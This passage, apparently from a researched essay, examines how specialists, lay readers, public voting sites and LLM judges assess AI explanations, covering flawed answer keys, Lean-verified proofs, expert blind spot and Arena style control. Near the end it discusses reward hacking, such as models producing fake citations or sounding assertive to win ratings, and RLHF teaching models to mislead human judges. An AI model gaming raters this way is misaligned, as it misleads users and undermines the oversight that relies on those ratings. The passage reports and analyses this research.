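Dekoninck and colleagues verified expertise more carefully. They contacted each judge personally and chose people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Judges received undergraduate problems only if they were qualified to mark them, and any judge could decline a proof if they lacked the expertise or found it too convoluted.

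Few studies take this much care to match specialists to material within their field. A cardiologist who rates an answer about skin disease has medical training but may know little about the latest treatments for it. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found that scientists were still drawn to irrelevant detail in explanations from outside their field, which suggests that matching matters.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for a similar effect in HealthBench and found that physicians disagreed about as often inside their specialty as outside it (p = 0.40). But they had to infer the physicians' specialties from the cases each physician had marked, and on average a physician's most common specialty covered only 42% of those cases. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that their test could easily have missed a real effect. It also measured only disagreement, and two physicians outside their specialty could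 agree on a mistake.

Specialists are expensive, so studies often give them little time. The 13 judges of the Open Proof Corpus finished in four weeks. If proofs marked by two judges are counted twice, each judge marked an average of about 430, or 15 every day. Dekoninck and colleagues say that judges could not reasonably spend hours on each problem. Haste may explain some of the errors the judges overlooked, but the number is unknown because there was no slower group for comparison.

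### Wrong answers in the answer key

Researchers can avoid relying on raters' opinions by using questions with official answers, but specialists write those answers too. Humanity's Last Exam, a standard test for AI models, has about 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many fields. In 2025, the research non-profit FutureHouse checked the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research, first with an AI search tool and then with human specialists. It estimated that about 29% of the answers conflicted with that research.

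The exam's organisers then arranged their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and reported that specialists disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They also announced a version of the exam that they would keep revising. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions whose answers had passed its checks.

Time pressure was part of the problem, because the exam's reviewers did not have to verify an answer's full reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes.

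The selection process also favoured questions with wrong official answers. The organisers wanted questions that the best models failed, so they screened out those that models answered correctly. Suppose that specialists submit 100 questions, five of which have a wrong official answer, and that models can solve 80% of the other 95. The screening removes 76 sound questions and leaves 19. It also leaves nearly all of the five bad ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. If all five remain, the error rate rises from 5% to about 21% (5 out of 24). These numbers are illustrative, but the same thing will happen whenever researchers select questions on which models disagree with the official answer.

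Some of what looks like annotator error can also come from debatable choices in the specialist's answer key. Hartmann's instructions classed words such as "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many annotators chose the category for unspecified people, which was more consistent with the other instructions. Hartmann later revised the categories. Accepting the annotators' choice on the three affected comments raised the average score of the 20 best-performing annotators slightly, from 78.5% to 79.7%.

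### Proofs that few people can check

Some explanations are so long and specialised that even experts can't check them quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts presenting an internal model's results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Finding a wrong sign means following the argument to that line, though anyone with some training can understand the error once someone points it out.

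About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, points out that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code.

A formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Writing one used to take far too long for routine use. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians who subscribe to a leading model can now check their own papers this way (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*).

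When Lean accepts a proof, the statement in the code follows from the axioms, regardless of how fluent the accompanying manuscript is. Nobody has to judge whether a step looks convincing. This avoids most of the problems with having people rate correctness, including halo effects, haste and prejudice against AI.

But someone still has to confirm that the code states the same theorem as the manuscript. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the version in the code is false because $a = b = c = 0$ is a solution. This error is fairly harmless because Lean would reject any attempted proof of a false statement. The greater risk is a statement that is true but weaker than the theorem in the manuscript.

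According to Xena, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems does not state the manuscript's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one manuscript presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is instead a corollary from the manuscript. Xena still calls this an impressive achievement.

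A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements easily, but not always. An AI company called Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. Running the code can also be difficult, as with the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

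A checked proof can also be a poor explanation. On a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a commentator's impression that most or all of OpenAI's manuscripts were hard to read, even for experts. The commentator expects people to produce more enlightening versions eventually. A colleague had already got a better-written version of one manuscript from Claude, Anthropic's model. Clearer prose can be easy to get, but Lean checks only the code, so a rewrite could introduce errors that aren't in the formal proof.

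Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints*, used both a formal checker and human raters on the same kind of material. They took 1,050 snapshots of unfinished logic proofs from records of students' homework, and had a language model suggest the next step for each one and explain the suggestion. A program checked the suggestions and found 75% of them correct. Two experts, who had taught or researched logic for two to four years, rated about a fifth of the explanations from 1 to 4:

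| Criterion | Average score | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules and fits the student's proof so far | 3.90 | 0.85 |
| Clear | 3.09 | 0.92 |
| Gives a reason for the step | 2.24 | 0.92 |
| Shows how the step helps with the larger proof | 1.66 | 0.79 |

The experts agreed closely, probably in part because they had refined the criteria together. But the scores they gave for following the rules are hard to reconcile with the program's results. An average of 3.90 out of 4 means that at most a tenth of the scores were below 4. If a quarter of the suggestions in their sample were wrong, as in the full set, at least 60% of the scores for the wrong ones must have been 4. The two experts therefore often both approved a step that the program rejected, unless their sample contained unusually few wrong suggestions.

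The low scores for the last two criteria reflect faults that the program could not detect. It could confirm that a step was valid, but not that the explanation told a student why to take it. The experts already understood the proofs, so they could notice that the reason was missing. Their ratings are less informative about how much a student would have learned from the explanations.

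## Tests of what readers understand and do

The only way to find out how much students would learn from the explanations in Tithi's study is to have students read them. A specialist who rates the clarity of an explanation for beginners is only predicting how well it will work when beginners read it, which is the best argument for using non-specialists. In Bai's study, for example, the cancer patients found many of GPT-4's answers incomplete where the oncologists saw no problem.

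### What specialists expect beginners to find hard

In *Expert Blind Spot*, Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001) describe a study in which 105 schoolteachers ranked six types of mathematics problem from easiest to hardest for their students. Each type was either arithmetic or algebra, written as a story, an equation in words, or an equation in symbols. For example, the equation 4x + 10 = 38 could be written as a story about someone who pays $38 for four tickets and a $10 programme and wants to know the price of each ticket. A student can solve the story by subtracting 10 from 38 and dividing by 4, without writing an equation.

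Two groups of ninth-grade students (76 and 171), who had studied algebra for a year, solved fewer than 30% of the equations but more than 50% of the problems in words. The 39 high school teachers thought that equations would be easiest because they were "pure math", and that students would have to translate a story into an equation before solving it. The 30 middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics at university, expected the stories and word equations to be easiest.

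Nathan and colleagues compared the rankings with the students' results using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.733 for the middle school teachers and 0 for the high school teachers. Six types of problem make 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.733 means that the middle school teachers ordered 13 pairs correctly and 2 incorrectly. Nathan and colleagues attribute the high school teachers' mistake to an "expert blind spot". Experts carry out familiar steps automatically and remember little of how they did so, which makes it hard to notice what a beginner would struggle with.

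High school and middle school teachers differ both in their knowledge of mathematics and in the classes they teach. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (Nathan and Petrosino, 2003) helps separate these two differences with a study of 48 people who were training to teach in secondary schools. Those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems, whatever their training programme or teaching plans.

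In *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, Lo (2006) found the same pattern among 40 trainee teachers. But according to Lo, the participants in the 2003 study who knew more mathematics had also taken fewer courses on how to teach it, so a lack of teaching knowledge may have contributed. Lo also interviewed one trainee who did well on the algebra test and still expected problems stated in words to be easier, so the blind spot isn't inevitable.

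Experts also underestimate how long beginners need. For *The curse of expertise* (1999), Hinds asked experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. In a second study, Hinds experimentally varied people's expertise, which makes other differences between experts and novices less likely to explain the result. In both studies, people with more expertise made worse predictions, and techniques meant to reduce their underestimates had little effect.

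These underestimates are an example of the curse of knowledge, which also affects people who have only just learned something. In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, participants studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated how many novices would know the answers. Learning the answers made their estimates less accurate.

Economists have modelled the curse as a weighted average. Applied to a specialist who is judging clarity, the model is

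$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{own understanding} + (1-w) \times \text{beginners' understanding}$$

where $w$ is 0 for someone who is free of the curse and 1 for someone who assumes that everyone knows what they know. Suppose that 30% of beginners can follow one explanation and 60% can follow another, and that the specialist follows both completely. With $w = 0.5$, the specialist would estimate 65% and 80%. Both estimates are too high, but the clearer explanation still comes out ahead.

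In this model, the curse of knowledge mostly makes specialists lenient about clarity, which matters little to researchers who only want to know which explanation is clearer. The expert blind spot is more serious because it can reverse a ranking, as it did for the high school teachers. Neither the teachers nor Hinds's experts rated explanations, so the size of either effect in ratings of clarity is uncertain.

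### Asking readers whether they understood

Asking beginners whether they understood an explanation is also unreliable, because they can overestimate their own understanding, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth. For *Information That Matters* (2024), researchers asked 24 people how well they understood an automated decision system. Before receiving any explanations, only four said they did not understand it well. Several lowered their ratings afterward, perhaps because they had learned how much they didn't know. Participants also meant different things by a "high" understanding, so equal ratings did not necessarily mean equal understanding.

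Testing readers gives different information from asking them to rate their own understanding, but researchers have to compare the two measures person by person to see whether they agree. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) reports on 271 people who saw explanations of recommendations for groups. Their average test score was 0.72 out of 1, and their average rating of their own understanding was 5.51 on a scale from 0 to 7. These averages would be the same even if the people who rated their understanding highest had scored lowest on the test.

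Self-ratings of understanding are sometimes accurate. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), 147 people answered questions about a rule for making fair decisions, and those who said they understood the rule better also scored higher. This may be because people can try a rule on an example and notice when they get stuck.

### Explanations that were partly wrong

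In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand less when an explanation is less correct, and whether they notice. They recruited 200 people online and showed them jagged lines that an AI system had supposedly sorted into two classes. There was no AI system; the researchers had added a peak to each line in Class A and a valley to each line in Class B. The lines already had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not tell by eye which one mattered.

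The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured band that showed which part of the line the system had used. One group saw the band in the right place, and for the others the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part. Participants practised on 20 lines, with feedback, and then predicted the class of another 20 without feedback. Guessing would get half right. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the system used.

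| Share of the band in the right place | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants did clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere above 70%, because accuracy hardly fell between 70% and 55%. But participants at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not have fallen much further.

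In the group with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and many of the rest did little better than guessing. Of those 23, only 12 could name the pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two described none. Some of these 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or struggled to put an abstract pattern into words. Who appears to have understood can therefore depend on whether people are asked to make predictions or to state the rule.

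People's opinions of their own understanding changed less than their performance did. At 100% correctness, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although nobody in those two groups got more than 15 predictions right. Participants also rated the explanations on other qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness. The ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with the number of correct predictions (at most 0.24), which suggests that they reflected a general impression, similar to a halo effect.

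When the heatmaps were fully correct, self-ratings correlated with performance at 0.28 to 0.43. At the other levels, most correlations were close to zero. Baer and colleagues conclude that self-ratings reflected performance only when the explanations were fully correct, but much of this pattern may come from the test itself. If everyone had guessed, scores on 20 predictions would have had a standard deviation of about 0.11. The actual standard deviation was 0.13 at both the 70% and 55% levels, so most of the differences between people in those groups were due to chance, and no self-rating could have correlated strongly with them.

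The 85% group provides better evidence, because its scores varied more (0.18) and most of the correlations were still near zero. But with 51 people, each correlation has a margin of error of almost 0.3.

### A placebo explanation

Explanations can also score well on quality without helping anyone do a task. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with a program that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. Language models wrote short explanations of 60 forecasts, using a method whose explanations had earlier scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

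The study used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of non-specialist human readers. These models made all 2,730 judgements and had also written the explanations, so the results may not apply to human readers.

In five experiments, the LLM judges did a task and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the figures behind the forecast, and in some conditions they also saw the explanation:

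| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Same task, with a placebo for comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict how a changed input affects the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
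| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

In the fourth experiment, the explanations accompanied only the examples. The last two rows come from the fifth.

None of the first four experiments found a significant gain in accuracy, but they could have missed a moderate one, and accuracy was slightly higher with the explanation in three of them. Estimating the error was also a poor test. The judges had to choose one of four sizes, and always choosing "medium" would have been correct for 29 of the 60 forecasts (48.3%), which is better than the accuracy in every condition of the first two experiments. An explanation of why the program made a forecast may also give little information about how far off the forecast was.

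The placebo was an explanation of a different week's forecast that read like a real one. The judges got 45.8% right with it and had an average confidence of 3.90. Neither result differed significantly from that with the real explanation. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of what it said. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The real explanation clearly raised confidence compared with no explanation (p = 0.002), but the placebo's effect was borderline (p = 0.051). In the first experiment, adding the explanation to the full set of figures did not significantly raise confidence.

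Lukassen and colleagues cite Shymanski, Brue and Sen, who found that users were as satisfied with placebo explanations as with explanations they could act on.

The largest effect was in the fifth experiment. The researchers falsified the household's past electricity use so that cold weeks looked low and warm weeks looked high, which made the forecasts unreliable. The explanations accurately described how the program had used these figures but did not mention that they were unusual for the season. With an explanation, the judges caught half as many of the unreliable forecasts as without one.

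Explanations seem to have made the judges more inclined to approve any forecast, while barely changing their ability to tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones. Without an explanation, the judges approved 95% of the reliable forecasts and 70% of the unreliable ones, for a sensitivity ($d'$) of 1.12 and a criterion of −1.08, where a lower criterion means more leniency. With an explanation, they approved 98.3% and 85%, for a $d'$ of 1.09 and a criterion of −1.58. Lukassen and colleagues instead describe this as a loss of the ability to detect bad forecasts. A warning about unusual inputs might help more than a better-written explanation.

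### Whether readers can see the structure

An explanation of how to do something should usually make clear what must be true before each step, what the step is for, and how the steps divide up the problem. In *Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation*, Dass, Bowlin and colleagues (2026) tried to get a language model to include all three. Their system, Ivy, answers students' questions in an online graduate course on AI, which covers a puzzle about ferrying guards and prisoners safely across a river. An answer from an earlier version of Ivy might include moving a guard back "while maintaining safety". The newer version uses a more formal description of the puzzle, so its answer can include checking that the arrangement is safe before the guard boards, crosses and gets out.

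Dass and colleagues compared both versions of Ivy with an ordinary GPT model and with one that could search the course transcripts. Each system answered 20 questions. For each question, a specialist noted which of the three kinds of structure a good answer should contain, and other raters then recorded which kinds they saw in each answer. For the newer version of Ivy, the raters' records matched the specialist's expectations 73% of the time for conditions, 79% for purposes and 74% for the division into steps. The specialists' own ratings of its answers matched 90% of the time.

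These other raters represent novices in the study, but they were developers on the project who knew the modelling method. Real students might recognise less of the structure. The percentages also depend on both how well raters recognise the structure and whether the answer contains it, so even a perceptive reader would fail to match the specialist's expectations if the structure were missing.

The results show that readers can recognise the expected structure in answers that are often wrong. For purposes, the raters matched the specialist's expectations almost as often for the model that searched the transcripts (78%) as for the newer version of Ivy (79%). Yet the specialists judged only 7 of that model's 20 answers fully correct, compared with 13 of Ivy's. Dass and colleagues did not ask the other raters to judge correctness, and did not test whether students learned from the answers.

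### What beginners can and cannot measure

Testing beginners can show whether an explanation conveys its content. The simplest test is to have them answer questions about it without looking back, or apply it to a new case. They can also mark the sentence where they got lost. These reports are more trustworthy than claims to have understood everything, because people often miss gaps in their understanding but rarely think they are confused when they aren't. A specialist may need to work out the cause, since a reader who gets lost in the fourth sentence may have needed a definition in the first.

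These tests don't show whether what readers learned is true. GPT-3's answer about subcutaneous emphysema is short and clear, and most people could report after reading it that it says lung reduction surgery might help. They would get full marks on a comprehension test based on the answer, but what they learned could mislead them about their treatment. A clearer explanation can make this worse by teaching the same error to more people.

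How people perform after seeing an explanation can reveal errors in it that they didn't notice. Baer's participants couldn't check the heatmaps, but their predictions got worse when the heatmaps were wrong. Baer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which people classified buildings by architectural style with help from an AI system. Those who had read incorrect explanations did worse even when they later classified buildings on their own. In both cases, the researchers could measure the harm only because they knew the right answers. Sometimes no specialist has to supply the answer, as when a beginner follows an explanation of a bug and the program then runs.

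Success on a task doesn't prove that an explanation is correct, though. One of ChatGPT's answers in Dahlkemper's study correctly said that the solid cylinder would reach the bottom of the slope first, but got the reason backwards. A student who believed it would still predict the winner correctly. The mistake would probably appear only if someone asked which cylinder puts more of its energy into spinning, and thinking of that question takes some knowledge of physics.

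## Public votes on models, and training on human ratings

Testing readers against known answers is slow because someone has to establish the correct answers first. Public voting sites skip that step. On the best-known site, Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena, now Arena), a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names and adds the vote to a public ranking. Developers advertise their positions in the ranking and also train models on such votes.

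### From votes to a ranking

Voting sites usually rank models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Each model has a score, $\beta$, and the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that one model beats the other:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B$$

Sites calculate the scores that best fit all the votes, so a model gains more by beating strong opponents than weak ones. They scale the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. If model A wins 64 of 100 votes against model B, its lead is $400 \times \log_{10}(64/36)$, or about 100 points.

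"Style control" adds a term for how the answers look:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the amount of some feature, such as length or bold text, in A's answer minus the amount in B's, and $\gamma$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning.

Suppose A and B meet 200 times. In 100 of these contests, both answers use the same amount of bold text ($\Delta = 0$), and each model wins 50. In the other 100, A's answer has more bold text ($\Delta = 1$), and A wins 64. A therefore wins 114 of the 200 votes, which gives it a lead of about 49 points when the style term is left out. When the style term is included, the even split in the first group gives $\beta_A = \beta_B$, so A no longer leads, and the second group gives $\gamma = \ln(64/36) \approx 0.58$.

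Whether it should disappear depends on why A won those extra votes. The bold text may have impressed people when the answers were equally good. Or A may have used bold text in answers that made several separate points, and those answers may have covered more than B's. The vote counts, and therefore $\gamma$, are the same in both cases.

Let $a$ be the direct pull of style on voters, and let $b$ be the amount by which quality tends to rise with style. Voters respond to both, so the votes follow $(a + b)\Delta$, and we can only estimate the sum, $\gamma = a + b$, from them. Style control subtracts all of $\gamma$, which removes a bias if $\gamma$ comes mostly from $a$ but discards information about quality if it comes mostly from $b$. To separate the two, a site would have to show the same answer with and without bold text to randomly chosen voters, much as the four-version design does.

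### Bold text and varied vocabulary

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this method to 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. They measured formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. Many of these features occur together. For example, long answers tend to have more lists and bold text. As a result, the estimate for one feature often changed when the researchers added the others.

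Bold text and vocabulary variety had the steadiest links with winning. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning. For the same difference in vocabulary variety, the share of different words in each stretch of 50, the odds were 16.8% higher. In an otherwise even contest, these advantages would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6% and 53.9%, respectively. Longer answers had 8.3% higher odds.

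The link with bold text seems somewhat stronger for explanations. After adjusting for other formatting but not for length or language, it was 26.7% for requests to explain something and 19.0% for all votes. Zilinskas and colleagues identified these requests with simple, unvalidated keyword rules, so the comparison is rough.

Small advantages matter in a close ranking. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the live site in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th on the raw votes to first, and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

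Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't use votes, because the adjusted ranking looks more believable to anyone who already expects GPT-5.3 to be the better model. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with all seven tests than the raw ranking did. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw votes, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. These differences could be due to chance, and GPT-5.3 was not among the 38, but the results don't suggest that style control brought the ranking closer to ability.

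Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 3.1% higher odds when they had asked more than one. The figure for vocabulary variety barely changed. Voters may rely less on visible cues when they have more information, as the earlier model of style and noise would predict. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

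### How much accuracy counts

The best evidence that voters do respond to correctness comes from *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, in which Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 English-language votes on Arena from 2024 and 2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored every answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. They then estimated how accuracy, style and model identity affected votes, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows voters' tastes to differ.

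| Difference between two otherwise identical answers | How often the first wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 60% |
| With a table against without | 54% |

Accuracy had a larger effect than any feature of style, but mostly because voters rejected bad answers. GLM's instructions allowed an answer scored 7 to contain a minor error or an unsupported claim. Correcting such a fault helped an answer slightly less than an extra standard deviation of length did. Voters seem to reject clearly wrong answers but either miss or forgive smaller errors.

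These results depend on how well GLM judged accuracy. It had only the question and the answer, with no answer key. Fradkin and colleagues checked its ratings against those of another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of human specialists. The two models put an answer in the same band (low, middle or high) 81% of the time. But Claude agreed with only 46% of GLM's middle-band ratings, and that band is where the subtler errors should be.

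If GLM's mistakes were random, they would make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. Mistakes that GLM shares with voters would make it look more important. If a confident falsehood fooled both GLM and a voter, the answer would get a high accuracy score and win the vote, and the analysis would count this as the voter rewarding accuracy. Shared mistakes are a real risk, because the LLM judge in Szymanski's study agreed more with lay users than with specialists. Fradkin and colleagues instructed GLM to ignore style, and found that its disagreements with Claude were not related to length, tables or emoji. This is reassuring, but comparing the two models can't reveal errors that both missed.

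The accuracy score also covered more than factual truth. An answer could get a 0 or 1 for failing to address a factual question, and GLM marked purely creative answers partly on whether they followed the instructions. Voters can notice either fault without subject knowledge. Before any statistical modelling, the answer with the higher score won 58% of contests where the scores differed, with tied votes counted as half a win.

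Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, assuming that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer inaccurate answers fits the data equally well. A model that sorts users into three groups fits better than either. In that model, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it 5.3 times the average. This last group accounts for about 90% of all the weight on accuracy.

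The data don't include voters' backgrounds, so they can't show whether this 17% are the specialists. The groups may also not be distinct sets of people. Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as independent, so the same person could belong to one group when asking about a drug dose and another when asking for a birthday poem.

### Clinicians as voters

MedArena is a voting site for clinicians, who ask their own medical questions. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,571 votes from 357 users. The site checks the credentials of clinicians in the United States, and asks those elsewhere to supply theirs. Most users who gave their profession were physicians.

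Bold text was associated with winning here too (p < 0.001), while lists were associated with losing. Length had no clear association with winning after controlling for formatting and for which model wrote the answer. Trained people's votes therefore also correlate with a surface cue. It is unknown whether this correlation is weaker than among the general public, because Zilinskas and colleagues measured differences in formatting on another scale, and the two sites had different questions and models. Controlling for style changed the ranking of models little (ratings with and without style control had a correlation of 0.96).

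Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. This doesn't mean that clinicians cared less about accuracy, because when both answers are accurate, a voter has to choose on something else. (The paper's abstract also puts clarity of presentation ahead of accuracy, but its results section puts accuracy second.)

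Some voters gave reasons that required specialist knowledge. One recognised a neurofibrillary tangle, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, in a microscope image and rejected an answer that had invented a balloon-shaped structure in the cell. Another noticed that an answer cited a nonexistent reference. But MedArena has no independent record of which answers were correct, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive wrong answers may have won too often. Voters took a median of 55 seconds per vote, which left little time to look anything up.

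### Good charts and weaker statistics

Data analysis is a useful test because a report can have excellent charts but a wrong conclusion. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) set up a site where people submit their own data and compare two complete reports on it. They collected 2,038 votes from 779 users, then had three LLM judges compare 500 of the same pairs.

In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5%), while the three judges chose it in 68% to 78%. One pair concerned survival analysis, the study of how long it takes until an event such as death or equipment failure. All three judges preferred the same report, and two explained that it allowed for cases in which the event had not yet happened and didn't treat a non-significant difference as proof of no difference.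 The user preferred the other report, which had better charts. Readers need some training in statistics to see why the judges' reasons matter.

The comparison favours the judges because they also decided which report was more correct. The users' 15 out of 37 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so their choices are consistent with chance. The result suggests that users did not reliably choose the more correct report when the charts favoured the other one, but it doesn't show that they preferred errors. Users often thought they were choosing on accuracy, which they cited in 48.5% of the votes with a recorded reason, second only to completeness at 60.9%. Sun and colleagues don't describe the users' training.

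### Voters become stricter

Voters' standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only contests between models that did not change during that period. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

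The rise was not just due to a change in who was voting. Chen and colleagues could roughly follow individual voters through identifiers based on internet addresses, and the voters they followed became stricter over time. Newcomers were also stricter from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise either, because it remained after they adjusted for the difficulty and language of the questions. They suggest that people came to expect more as better models appeared.

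During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. Voters therefore became less lenient but still ranked the models the same way. Their sensitivity to correctness may still have changed, since Chen and colleagues used the votes themselves to decide which model was stronger. The data also can't show whether people raised their standards or looked more closely and found more faults. In either case, a "both are bad" vote from 2024 doesn't mean the same thing as one from 2023, and a developer who trains a model on both is mixing two standards.

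### Who the voters are

Little is known about the expertise of voters on the general sites. Compar:IA's data contain no user identifiers or demographic information, and Arena's voters are anonymous and self-selected. Wu and colleagues describe most Arena users as laypeople but give no source for this.

Some public votes come from specialists, and whether a voter is one depends on the question. A programmer is a specialist when asking about a bug but not when asking about a skin rash. Voters also write their own questions. Some test models with questions they can already answer, but people often ask because they don't know the answer, in which case even a specialist may be judging at the limit of what they know.

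### A model tuned for votes

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. In its announcement, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which people could not download. Arena's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to optimise for human preference. They changed their policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could examine the answers. When they added the version Meta had released, it ranked about 32nd.

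The gap between second and 32nd place suggests that a developer can raise a model's rank a great deal by tuning it for votes. The rankings don't show whether the experimental version was also less accurate or voters simply liked its manner more. Wu and colleagues point to a broader criticism of Chatbot Arena, that developers could submit private models trained specifically to do well there.

### When ratings become rewards

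Much chatbot training works in a similar way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human ratings or comparisons of answers and train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. For comparisons, the reward model usually calculates a score from the text of each answer and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to those scores.

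The direct effect of style, $a$, is more serious in training than on a voting site, where it only distorts the ranking of existing answers. In training, the language model can raise its reward by producing more of whatever style raters like, and the reward doesn't discourage errors that raters don't notice.

A model is reward hacking when it does better on a stand-in for the goal but worse on the goal itself. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a clear case. Raters can distinguish an answer with real sources from one that only looks sourced by checking the sources, but developers leave out this expensive step when they collect preferences.

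The experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that confidence could work in the same way. Their crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive, and gave higher overall quality scores to texts that seemed more assertive. A model trained on such scores could increase its reward by sounding more assertive. Hosking and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training on human feedback does make models disproportionately assertive. But the models they compared also differed in other ways, and a good answer may seem more assertive because it is good.

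### More convincing, no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the danger directly by having people judge answers a model gave before and after it was trained on human ratings. In one task, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Both tasks had known right answers.

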